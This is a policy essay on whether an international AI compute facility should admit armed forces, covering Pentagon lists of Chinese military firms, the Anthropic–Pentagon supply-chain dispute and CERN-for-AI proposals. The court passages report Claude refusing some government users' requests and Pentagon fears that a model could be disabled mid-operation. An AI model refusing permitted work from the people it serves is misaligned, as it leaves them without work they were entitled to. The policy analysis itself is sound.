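| Fusion zone | 6 | Any firm in a zone, whatever it makes |
| Sales to the military | 0 | Many of the 1,560 winners of military AI contracts in 2023 and 2024 |
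| Product with substantial military use | 0 | Nearly every maker of chips, drones, sensors or AI models |

State ownership is weaker evidence of military work than its place at the top of the table suggests. For 22 of the 80 entries, the notice cites only ties to SASAC. These companies include China State Shipbuilding, which builds warships, but also China Three Gorges, which runs dams, and CRRC, which makes trains. The published reasons don't show which of them supplies the navy. Ownership helps identify an applicant's backers, but an operator still has to check what those owners do, and it should set an ownership threshold high enough to ignore a $200,000 shareholding.

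Awards are the worst of the five indicators of military ties. China's industry ministry had named more than 14,000 Little Giants by 2024 under a programme to support specialised smaller manufacturers. The solar-panel maker JA Solar and the drone maker Autel Robotics are on the list solely because of their awards. The technology-centre title that defeated DJI's argument belongs to 1,636 organisations, including, according to DJI, some well-known foreign ones. Most governments subsidise promising technology companies, so a facility that treated state help as a military tie would have to turn away a large share of the start-ups it was built for.

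The zone test is simple to check against an address, but the address doesn't show what work is done there, so a location in a zone is at most a reason to ask more questions. The test applies to six companies, including BYD and the display maker BOE. The notice does not name the zones, so outsiders can't count the firms inside them.

None of the published reasons mentions a sale to the armed forces. The closest is the entry for Geosun, a navigation company with a military production licence. Only 25 entries cite any tie to the People's Liberation Army or the armed police. The rest, more than two-thirds of the list, cite ties to other parts of the Chinese state. The Pentagon may know of sales that it keeps secret. But of the five criteria, sales come closest to what most people would mean by a military supplier, and outsiders can check some of those sales.

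Friedman applied a test of substantial military use to lidar and drones. The test works tolerably well for finished products, because a court can look at how armies have used them. A model that hasn't been trained yet has no such record, so the test would let an operator exclude anyone it wanted to.

An operator could combine the better parts of these tests by checking first for recent military sales above a modest amount, then tracing majority owners, and then reviewing the proposed project. It would accept a Little Giant that makes hospital scanners and reject a CETC institute that builds command systems. It would wrongly flag fewer harmless firms than the Pentagon's list does, but it would miss firms that supply the military secretly.

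### One country's lists, under one country's law

An international body could not run such a list the way the Pentagon does. The secretary of defense can draw on intelligence agencies, and the law lets the government show a judge secret evidence that the company never sees. A facility with Chinese and American staff would have no intelligence agencies and no judge whom both sides trusted with secrets. It would depend on tips from its members, mostly about their rivals.

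The operator of a shared facility would not get much deference. American judges give the Pentagon the benefit of the doubt because they regard national security as the government's business, but an arbitrator hearing a complaint from a rejected Chinese laboratory would have no similar reason to trust the operator's inference from a news article. The laboratory's government would also object. The operator would therefore need better evidence than the Pentagon had against DJI, and would have less power to collect it.

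The criteria would also be hard to edit for international use, because Congress wrote the law about Chinese companies and named Chinese ministries in it. A version that every member could sign would have to apply the same wording to American, French and Indian ministries, subsidies and arms contracts.

The procedure from the Hesai case transfers more easily. The operator could send an applicant its provisional reasons and the evidence it is free to share, then wait for a written reply before deciding. WuXi met Pentagon officials twice and wrote to them again on the day of the listing, but it saw the department's report only after it had sued. If the department had sent it the page with the 5.32 percent figure before the listing, WuXi's finance staff could have found the mistake in an afternoon. This procedure would also warn applicants with something to hide, so the operator should copy the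 ownership and staff records before writing to them.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on rented computing that applies regardless of a customer's military ties. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop buyers from getting round chip controls through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A games studio in Shanghai and a missile maker in Beijing therefore face the same restriction. The rule is much easier to apply than section 1260H, since a headquarters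 is hard to hide. It would also apply to a shared facility that used American chips, so a pool open to Chinese companies might need an American licence before its operators could decide anything about those companies' military ties.

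## American AI companies that also work for the Pentagon

A rule against any applicant with a military customer would exclude many Chinese drone makers from a shared machine, but it would also exclude most of the leading American AI developers. In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each (CDAO, 2025). These companies have plenty of chips today, but under a global compute cap they would want whatever extra capacity a pool offered, and few other applicants could use thousands of chips at once.

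Anthropic has since spent much of 2026 in court against the Pentagon, after refusing to allow two military uses of its model, Claude. The dispute gives some idea of how a powerful government may react when an AI supplier limits military use.

### Four awards and looser company rules

The four ceilings add up to $800 million, more than the known value of all the Chinese military AI contracts in the study by McFaul and colleagues. This doesn't show which military spends more on AI, because the Pentagon may spend less than the ceilings and the study leaves out secret contracts. But an operator that rejected a Chinese firm over a $170,000 contract would find it hard to justify ignoring the American awards.

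The companies had already relaxed their rules on military use. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company dropped those words but kept a ban on developing weapons. Meta's terms for its Llama models banned military use until November 2024, when Meta made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. In February 2025 Google revised its published principles, deleting a promise not to build AI for weapons.

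Anthropic also allowed military use of its models, but with more restrictions. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and by January 2026 Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

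In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model. It tightened its demands on suppliers on 9 January 2026, when Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary (who now uses the title secretary of war), told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. OpenAI announced a new Pentagon deal on 27 February, the day the government broke with Anthropic. In a leaked memo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the deal's reported safeguards "safety theater".

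### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

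Amodei objected to autonomous weapons on technical grounds, arguing that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he was more worried about the law, because AI can be used to watch Americans in ways that lawmakers had not considered when they wrote the existing rules. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it found these terms unacceptable.

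The Pentagon refused to accept either limit, although it denied wanting to do what they prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The two sides disagreed mainly about who could rule out a use. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported. That is a strong argument in a democracy, where voters can replace a president but not a chief executive. An army might refuse to buy a restricted product for that reason, but the argument does not show that a company should have to sell an unrestricted one.

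On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic.

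### Two designations and two rulings

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws. Both let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from certain contracts and subcontracts, but they define the risk differently, and Anthropic had to challenge its designation under each law in a different court.

| | Section 3252 (2010 law) | Section 4713 (2018 law) |
|---|---|---|
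| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Outcome | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Finding on free speech | The government retaliated for criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

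The Pentagon's reasons came mostly from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary and the Pentagon's negotiator. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also objected that the company wanted a say in operational decisions. He later explained that this objection referred to a December 2025 meeting where Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception to one of the bans.

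He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says that media reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, but Michael still saw a risk that Claude would stop working when soldiers needed it.

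In California, Judge Rita Lin found little evidence for these fears. Once Claude runs on Pentagon systems, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before approving it. Government lawyers eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. They argued instead that the Pentagon could no longer trust Anthropic, partly because of its statements to the press.

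Judge Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for public criticism. She pointed out that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, to say that they were "very close" to a deal. She also found that the 2010 law applies to covert sabotage by an adversary, and that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage. The Pentagon had not really addressed milder measures, and Michael's office had done a risk assessment that the rules assign to the under secretary for intelligence. Nobody defended Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic, and the government admitted that no statute authorized it.

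The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the broader law. The opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relies on Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, and notes that Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. (One group of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.)

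Much of the case depended on the meaning of two verbs. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. On this reading, a company that trains a model to refuse a task manipulates it to deny a function, whatever the company's motives, and the majority accepted that Anthropic's were noble. In response to the point about remote access, the majority said that the Pentagon will need newer versions of Claude and that Anthropic shapes each of them through training.

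Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" appears in a list with words such as "sabotage", so it should cover only deliberate and deceptive subversion. She warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

Her reading fits the purpose of the law better. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's definition could cover almost any commercial AI model and leave the Pentagon to choose which companies to punish. The majority's practical concern is harder to dismiss, because nobody can test how a model would respond to every order it might receive in a war. But that concern justifies buying a different model. Judge Lin said the Pentagon was free to do so, and Anthropic had offered to help. The government argued that an ordinary change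 of supplier would not keep Claude out of its subcontractors' products, but Judge Lin replied that existing rules appeared to deal with risky subcontractors.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now the designation under the 2018 law stands, so the Pentagon and its contractors may not use Claude in Pentagon work. Other agencies may use it, and contractors may use it in the rest of their business.

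### How a state might treat a facility that limits military use

The operator of a facility with a civilian-use clause would also set and enforce limits on what users may do there. If the appeals ruling survives, the Pentagon could try to bar its contractors from using such a facility for Pentagon work. Some contractors would probably avoid the facility altogether rather than keep that work separate from the rest. After the government's announcements about Anthropic, more than a hundred of the company's business customers asked about the consequences of dealing with it. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a non-military contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

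The Pentagon's reaction to the phone call suggests that if a treaty's defence exception required militaries to get an international operator's approval for each use, a major military would probably see this as a foreign veto over its operations. EuroHPC avoided this problem by telling its director to grant access whenever the Union asks. A global facility could instead list permitted military uses in advance, such as ocean forecasting and medical research, and exclude all others.

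A shared facility would also have more control over its users than Anthropic had over the Pentagon. Anthropic could not monitor or stop anything on military systems, so it could not enforce its written limits. The operator of a shared machine can read the logs and cancel a job, so a ministry that relied on the machine during a war would have good reason to worry about being cut off. The ministry would be wise to keep urgent work on its own chips, even if the access rules allowed that work on the shared machine.

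The comparison with Anthropic has limits. Claude was already part of the Pentagon's systems when the argument began, whereas an army that had never used the facility could not lose access to it during an operation. The United States would also have signed the facility's treaty and accepted its clause on military use in return for something, while Anthropic, a private company, wrote its own terms. Washington has never treated CERN's ban on military work as a threat, but no army depends on particle physics as it may come to depend on AI.

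Anthropic's case involves one company and one administration, and a judge found that the administration had acted partly out of anger at criticism. Another government might have bought a different model instead. Anthropic could invoke the US Constitution, while an international operator would probably have to rely on its member governments to bargain for it.

### Five applicants under the same tests

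The American companies make it harder to write an access rule that works for everyone. An operator could apply four simple tests to the same five applicants, whose figures here are invented for illustration:

- A subsidiary of a Chinese defence conglomerate makes hospital scanners and sells nothing to the military. It wants to train a model that finds tumours.
- A climate laboratory belongs to one of China's Seven Sons universities, which gets 30 percent of its income from defence work. The laboratory wants to model monsoon rainfall.
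- An American AI company has yearly sales of $20 billion and earns $100 million of that from the Pentagon. It wants to train a general-purpose model.
- A European arms maker gets 70 percent of its revenue from armed forces, and its government owns 30 percent of the shares. It wants to design a quieter airliner engine.
- A start-up has sales of $2 million, including $20,000 from its country's army. It wants to train a model that spots crop disease in drone photographs.

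An applicant fails the ownership test if an armed force, a defence ministry or a weapons maker owns at least half of it. It fails the contract test if it has a current military contract, and the revenue test if it gets 10 percent or more of its revenue from military customers. The purpose test requires only that the project itself be civilian. The first three tests apply to the legal body that signs the application, which for the climate laboratory is its university.

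| Applicant | Ownership | Any military contract | 10% revenue threshold | Purpose of the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese scanner maker | Fails | Passes | Passes (0%) | Passes |
| Seven Sons climate laboratory | Passes | Fails | Fails (30%) | Passes |
| American AI company | Passes | Fails | Passes (0.5%) | Unclear |
| European arms maker | Passes | Fails | Fails (70%) | Passes |
| Start-up | Passes | Fails | Passes (1%) | Passes |

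Every applicant passes at least two tests and none passes all four, so an operator that required all four would reject everyone.

The ownership test gives the oddest results, because it admits a weapons maker and rejects a scanner maker. If the operator lowered the threshold to 25 percent and counted any government as a disqualifying owner, the test would exclude the weapons maker, but also the Chinese university and public universities and state hospitals everywhere else.

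Only the scanner maker passes the contract test, even though it belongs to a defence conglomerate. The test would exclude the start-up over $20,000 in contracts, and it would have excluded all four companies that received Pentagon awards in 2025. The United States would be unlikely to join a pool that applied this test.

The 10 percent threshold would suit the United States much better than China. It admits a company that earns $100 million a year from the Pentagon and rejects a Chinese university that may earn far less from the People's Liberation Army. China would object, with some justification. A limit of $1 million a year would reverse the advantage, because the AI company would fail and the start-up would pass. A percentage favours countries whose armies buy from huge companies with many other customers, while a fixed sum favours countries whose armies buy from many small suppliers.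 Members would therefore argue about which kind of limit to use before they argued about how high to set it.

Which legal body the operator assesses matters as much as the threshold. If it assessed the whole conglomerate, the scanner maker would fail the contract test and almost certainly the revenue test. If it assessed only the climate laboratory, and the laboratory had no defence money of its own, it would pass both. Both applicants are Chinese, so China would want the operator to assess individual laboratories and subsidiaries. The Pentagon, whose list of Chinese military companies includes many subsidiaries, would want it to assess their owners.

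The purpose test comes closest to what most people would consider fair for the scanner maker and the climate laboratory. It also admits the arms maker's civilian engine, which seems reasonable if inspectors can check that the design is used only in airliners. The test is hardest to apply to the AI company, because a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The operator could admit the company on condition that it never supply the resulting model to an armed force.

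That condition would conflict with the Pentagon's contracts. A company that must offer the Pentagon "any lawful use" of a model could not sell it a model that the pool's terms reserve for civilians. It would need separate models, one trained on its own chips for the Pentagon and another in the pool for everyone else. Training two frontier models is expensive, and a compute cap might make it impossible. The company would probably train its best model on its own chips and use the pool for smaller civilian ones, which would free still more of its own capacity for models it could sell to the Pentagon.

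## Proposals for an international AI facility: civilian only, or open to defence

Proposals for international AI facilities cover protecting models from theft in much more detail than whether armed forces may use them. A few separate civilian from military work, and one planner has doubts about where he drew the line. The proposals also differ on whether the facility would be one of many or the only place in the world to train advanced models, which affects how much armed forces would lose if they were excluded.

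### How the main plans treat armed forces

Many of these plans are called a "CERN for AI". *A CERN for AI is a distraction* cites a Simon Institute count of 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that have used the label. They range from an institute that tests other people's models to a joint project to build the most advanced ones. An army would want access to the joint project much more than to the testing institute.

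In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, describes a joint project to pool resources and run AI infrastructure openly, "for civilian rather than military purposes". A growing coalition of companies and countries would secure its chips and data centres, work on safety, build AI well beyond human intelligence and then distribute it around the world.

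Brundage treats his own definition as tentative. When he discusses military uses later in the essay, he writes "I'm not sure", and then "Perhaps we should actually not exclude military projects from the collaboration at all". He considers admitting defensive work, but also keeping the facility civilian while governments negotiate separate arms control agreements for less advanced AI, such as autonomous weapons.

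Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, separate civilian from military AI more firmly, though they propose regulating AI rather than supplying computing. An international organisation would certify countries for how well they oversee civilian AI. Certified countries would refuse imports from uncertified countries if the goods were made with AI, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. The scheme would cover all AI except that "built under the direct authority of the state" for sensitive work, such as that of armed forces or spy agencies. Trager and colleagues expect military arms control to be slow and don't want rules for companies to wait for it.

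Their definition is unclear about a model that a company builds for the general market and later sells to the Pentagon. The model would seem to count as civilian, because it was not built under the state's authority. But they also write that the context in which people use the technology separates the two domains, and on that reading the Pentagon's copy would be military.

The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024), a short summary of a $15,000 grant, describes a proposal by Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, for an agency like the IAEA and a facility like CERN. Only countries that signed a verifiable commitment to safe computing could build up large stocks of chips. The facility would train all frontier models and distribute them under the agency's supervision. The summary does not mention military users.

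In a longer paper, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield describes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. He expects it to be more "peaceful" and less prone to misuse than a project run by one state or by large technology companies. Governments can interpret "peaceful" broadly enough to include defence, as the European Space Agency's history shows, and a partnership of military allies would probably do so.

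The Centre for Future Generations, a research institute in Brussels, has designed a European version. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, estimates that it would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. The facility would have two security tiers, with most research in the lower, more open one. The upper tier would hold the riskiest models and "certain defensive technology programs", such as automated cybersecurity, the flagging of disinformation, and intelligence gathering. These categories could cover quite a lot of a defence ministry's work.

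*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving research with "dual-use potential" to in-house teams, but its chapters on governance and membership contain no rule on whether a defence ministry may commission that research. It also proposes renting spare computing capacity to private companies, so an arms maker might gain access as a customer before governments had agreed whether to admit the armed forces. It recommends setting up the facility as a joint undertaking, the legal form EuroHPC has. Governments removed EuroHPC's civilian focus in six months, so a civilian-use clause in another joint undertaking might not last long.

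The plan with the tightest control over AI has no rule on military users. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose one institution that alone may develop advanced AI, with a ban on training above about 10²⁴ FLOP everywhere else. Taken literally, the ban covers armies too. But member states would enforce it mainly through cloud companies, which already track the size of their customers' jobs, and this would miss an army that trains models in its own classified data centre. The plan would later add controls on chip sales, which would work better on new purchases than on chips an army already owned.

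A footnote in the same proposal suggests a "compute bank" that outsiders could use remotely while its operators monitored how much they used and for what. This is the closest MAGIC comes to sharing access time, and the footnote does not specify who the outsiders would be. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, tie MAGIC to a global compute cap and want "national-security grade standards" for the site, including clearances and an isolated network. Such standards would suit either a civilian or a military laboratory.

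| Plan | Operative words | Position of a defence ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage | "for civilian rather than military purposes" | Its military work is excluded, though he might change this |
| Trager and colleagues | "built under the direct authority of the state" | Its own AI is outside the scheme and free of its standards |
| Belfield's allied partnership | "peaceful" | Depends on who interprets the word |
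| Juijn and colleagues | "certain defensive technology programs" | Some of its projects would fit the upper tier |
| Petropoulos and colleagues | "dual-use potential" | Unsettled |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | None | It may not train advanced models, and has no stated right to use the consortium's |

Treaties to halt or cap AI raise the question of whether to cover military developers, even if they create no shared facility. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites several such texts and proposals, including one from the campaign group PauseAI. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes with a staged path towards a halt. If a halt applied only to civilian developers, a government could move its leading laboratory under the defence ministry and continue development there.

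People who write about CERN as a model for AI often leave out its ban on military work. In an article for Science|Business, Morten Irgens and Holger Hoos, who chair a European association of AI laboratories, give six reasons for CERN's success, including its treaty, stable funding and independence from industry, but not the ban. They also object to the European Commission calling its AI gigafactories "akin to a CERN for AI". The gigafactories certainly differ greatly from CERN on military use, because their rules already provide for security projects. Chatham House, the London research institute, names rivalry between the United States and China as an obstacle to a CERN for AI, but does not discuss whether either country's army could use it.

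### The case for keeping armies out

If rivals share a machine and one uses it for military work, the others are helping to pay for an army they may have to fight. They would object even if the work was harmless. Brundage wants the United States to lead his project, with early help from its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand). He also thinks the project can't put off the question of China for long. Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect that such a group had a military purpose, and a ban on military work would be one of the few ways to reassure them.

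A ban on military users would reassure members only if they could check that it was being followed. If they discovered a secret military user, they would probably trust the facility less than if they had known about that user from the start. A facility that can't inspect its users' work might therefore do better to admit military users openly than to promise a ban it can't enforce.

Openness is a weaker reason to exclude military users than the CERN name suggests, because the planners already expect a great deal of secrecy even without them. MAGIC's scientists would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives and face prison for leaking classified information. The upper tier of the European design would also be largely closed to outsiders. Excluding military users would not open up these parts of a facility, but it would do more for openness in ordinary research,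 where a university group wants to publish its results and a defence user would soon ask for exceptions.

Supporters of exclusion also hope to keep the pool out of an arms race. Brundage, who worries about "unsafe militarization of AI", suggests that countries could spend less on military AI if a large common project did most of the world's frontier work, because their adversaries' military systems would be a shrinking share of the total. This is plausible if the common project stays well ahead and its models do not end up in those military systems.

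Models trained at a civilian-only facility might well still reach military users. Brundage would distribute models through remote access, secure data centres and, at least for weaker versions, open weights, which armed forces could download like anyone else. Petropoulos and colleagues would start with open models, license riskier ones to selected firms, and keep the most dangerous ones on the facility's own machines, where customers could only send them questions. The operator could refuse military customers access to the licensed and hosted models, but not to the open ones. A civilian-only facility therefore needs rules on who receives its models as well as who uses its chips.

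### The case for letting them in

Excluded armies might persuade their governments to reject a compute cap, and they would fight it harder if they had more to lose. Under Brundage's plan, smaller AI projects would continue elsewhere, so an excluded army could keep its own machines and suppliers. Under MAGIC, it could not lawfully train an advanced model for its own needs and would suspect its rivals of cheating, so a major power seems very unlikely to accept those terms.

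A facility with a monopoly would therefore have to offer armies something, such as access for some defence work or proof that rival armies were also doing without. Trager and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving military AI out of their scheme. That could work for safety standards, but under a compute cap a state could relabel its civilian chips as military to avoid the limit.

Belfield suggests a Secure Chips Agreement that would bar countries from importing state-of-the-art chips unless they complied with the agency's safeguards. This threat would matter to an importer such as Brazil. It would matter less to the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and it will matter less to China as China makes more of its own. Other countries would worry most about the military programmes of these two.

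Admitting defence users would not stop states from keeping secret computing capacity. A defence ministry that uses the pool for weather forecasts may still have a hidden data centre for planning attacks. Brundage points out that a member with a secret AI project could also use its votes to slow the facility down while its own project caught up. Inspectors would still need ways to trace chips to find hidden capacity, and Scher and colleagues describe several.

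Another argument for admission is that the operator can observe any work it hosts, though an army can still choose which work to send. Suppose an army needs 20,000 chips in total. It sends logistics, translation and weather forecasting to the pool, which take 6,000, and keeps everything secret on its own 14,000. Inspectors then see only the 30 percent of the army's computing that worries other countries least. They would learn something about the army's methods and staff, but the other members could easily mistake this for knowledge of the army's work as a whole.

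Small states have a better argument against a ban on military users. The United States and China can give their armies large machines of their own, but a country like Estonia can't. Without a cap, a small country's army can rent chips from a cloud company or adapt an open model. A cap might make rented computing scarce or expensive, and the small country would then depend on a larger ally, even though the facility is intended to help states that are short of computing.

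A small state's army would still depend on the other members after being admitted to the facility, because they could cut off its access in a war. It would be safer if it trained its models on the shared compute and then ran them at home, provided the rules let it take a copy of the weights.

### Defensive work only

Brundage suggests that the facility might admit "defensively-oriented" military projects and share the results worldwide, making it harder for any country to gain an offensive advantage. The operator's staff or a panel of experts would have to decide which projects were defensive, and armies would have a strong incentive to describe theirs that way.

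Cybersecurity work is hard to classify as defensive or offensive, because a model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or help an attacker break in. Petropoulos and colleagues acknowledge that others could use advances in AI cybersecurity offensively. Intelligence gathering, which Juijn and colleagues list as defensive, is even harder to classify, because the same search tool can find a terrorist cell or officials whom a foreign service might blackmail.

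Brundage's idea of spreading the results suggests a workable test, which is to admit a defence project only if every member receives its results at the same time. An army could accept this condition if it wanted to protect its hospitals from hackers, but not if it wanted to keep a newly found flaw for its own attacks. Some members would still repair their systems faster than others, so the operator would have to give software makers time to fix a flaw before telling anyone else. The test would also exclude some genuinely defensive work, such as research on a missile defence system, if an attacker could use the results to get past it.

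### A separate partition

The facility could instead give defence users their own chips, staff and network. Brundage has proposed something similar for companies, which could share a site's power supply and guards but keep their chips separate. The European design has one to five computing campuses, so it could put a defence partition on a separate campus.

The proposed facility's two tiers separate work by how sensitive it is, not by whether it is civilian or military. A model that could help design a virus might share the upper tier with an intelligence service's search tool. Governments would have to meet strict cybersecurity requirements to access upper-tier research, and a country joining from outside the EU might also have to meet standards on freedoms and the rule of law. The cybersecurity requirements would be easier for a wealthy country's army to meet than for a poor country's health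 ministry.

Petropoulos and colleagues would let the institution's leadership assign each programme to a tier. If rivals share a facility that has a military partition, the members should set at least the partition's size themselves. Suppose defence users start with 10,000 of 100,000 chips, and the director may lend them another 2,000 each year to meet urgent demand. If nobody asks for the loans back, the partition will have doubled after five years without a vote. A fixed ceiling in the founding treaty would prevent this.

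A partition that keeps defence users' data from civilian users also prevents the members who helped pay for the site from seeing the defence work. Members may object to subsidising that work, and charging defence users the full cost would partly address the objection. The facility would still risk losing its chip supply if a government that controls chip exports objected to the partition, unless the partition belonged to a separate legal body.

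### Emergency access by vote

Members could also keep the facility civilian but vote to admit a military user during an invasion or a major cyberattack. EuroHPC's exception gives its members no vote on individual requests. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest a weighted supermajority for major decisions, with voting power that depends partly on what each country has invested. They don't propose it for emergencies, but if members used it for them, each country's say over admitting a military user would depend partly on its investment.

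Suppose ten countries run a facility, and half of the voting power is divided equally while the other half follows their contributions. The largest member pays 40 percent of the budget, its main rival pays 30 percent, and eight small members share the rest equally. The votes are then:

| Member | From the equal half | From contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest member | 5% | 20% | 25% |
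| Main rival | 5% | 15% | 20% |
| Each small member | 5% | 1.9% | 6.9% |

If emergency access needs two-thirds of the votes, either large member can block a request with the help of two small ones. A small state attacked by a friend of either large member would probably be refused. A simple majority would make requests easier to pass, but a large bloc could also vote to arm its own side. Brundage suggests that people chosen by lot might make some of the facility's decisions, since they would have no national stake, but probably no government would let them decide on its defence.

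Members could abuse the rule by renewing an emergency for years, so access should expire after a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, unless members vote to renew it. An army could still keep any model it had trained and copied from the facility. Members could reduce this risk by limiting emergency users to running existing models on the facility's machines. Existing models would also be more useful in a crisis, since training a large model can take months.

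### Civilian projects from defence bodies

The mildest compromise is to admit a defence body's civilian projects and reject its other projects. A navy could run an ocean forecast, and an army hospital could train a model to read scans. Petropoulos and colleagues propose a way to vet research programmes. The prospective leader of a programme spends three months refining the plan, then defends it before independent experts, who recommend whether to approve it. Defence applicants could go through the same process.

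The experts would need to look beyond the project's title, since an ocean forecast can also show a navy where sonar will miss a submarine. One safeguard is to require a civilian partner, such as a weather service, that wants the results and is free to publish them. The navy could still use a published forecast for its submarines, but every other navy could use it too.

A defence body might also use a civilian project to train staff who then go back to weapons work, and the project might free chips at home for military use. The operator can't do much about either. But small states would gain more from this option than from an outright ban, and their rivals could read everything the projects produced.

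### Intelligence services as users, guards and testers

An intelligence service might want to use the facility's computing, help protect the facility, or test its most dangerous models. A treaty that barred intelligence services from any role would exclude some of the people best able to keep the model weights safe.

Intelligence services are harder to admit as users than armies, because they spy on other members in peacetime. Brundage would consider giving them some of the project's technology to look for secret AI projects outside it, if participants still saw the project as neutral. They probably would not, because a tool that can find a hidden data centre in a non-member country could also find a member's secret air base. A neutral inspectorate could run the search instead and give every member the same findings, so that no national service held the tool. Intelligence services should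 not use the facility for their other work, because the members they spy on help pay for it.

As guards, they have skills that few companies can match. Juijn and colleagues use a scale of five security levels from RAND, an American research institute, and give rough figures for the resources behind each kind of attack:

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Resources behind the attack |
|---|---|---|
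| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime gangs and insiders | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading states' standard operations | $10 million |
| SL5 | Leading states' top-priority operations | $1 billion |

The European design starts with security levels SL3 and SL4 for its upper tier, while Brundage wants SL5. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached even SL3, and that companies might need help from their countries' intelligence agencies to reach the top levels. That help carries a risk, because the agencies that know most about preventing a billion-dollar theft are also the most capable of carrying one out.

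Brundage suggests that the US National Security Agency might regularly test the project's defences. He recognises that government help with security could turn into "capture by the national security state", or look like it, but he sees no better way to make the facility secure. An agency that finds flaws can report them or keep them for later use, and the operator can't tell whether it has kept any.

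Two rival services could test the site separately. Suppose each finds 70 percent of the flaws, independently of the other. Together they would find 91 percent. If one reported nothing, the operator would still learn of 70 percent, but the silent service would know of another 21 percent that nobody else had found. Rival testing therefore reduces the danger but does not remove it. The operator could also have the services attack a copy of the system that holds worthless weights, and let only its own staff guard the real one.

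Intelligence services can test whether a model could plan a serious cyberattack, because they know what real ones involve. Juijn and colleagues propose a unit that would assess dangerous abilities in the facility's models and in outside models, and report them to the relevant national bodies. This is reasonable in a union of mostly allied states. Among rivals, a report that a model can break into a particular kind of power station would warn the country that owns one, but it would also alert the others to a possible way to attack it.

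Outside testers should work inside the facility, on its machines, without taking any models away. The operator would send urgent findings first to whoever could fix the problem, then to all members at the same time. An intelligence service that tests a model should have no further right to use it, or testing would become an easy way around the ban on intelligence users.

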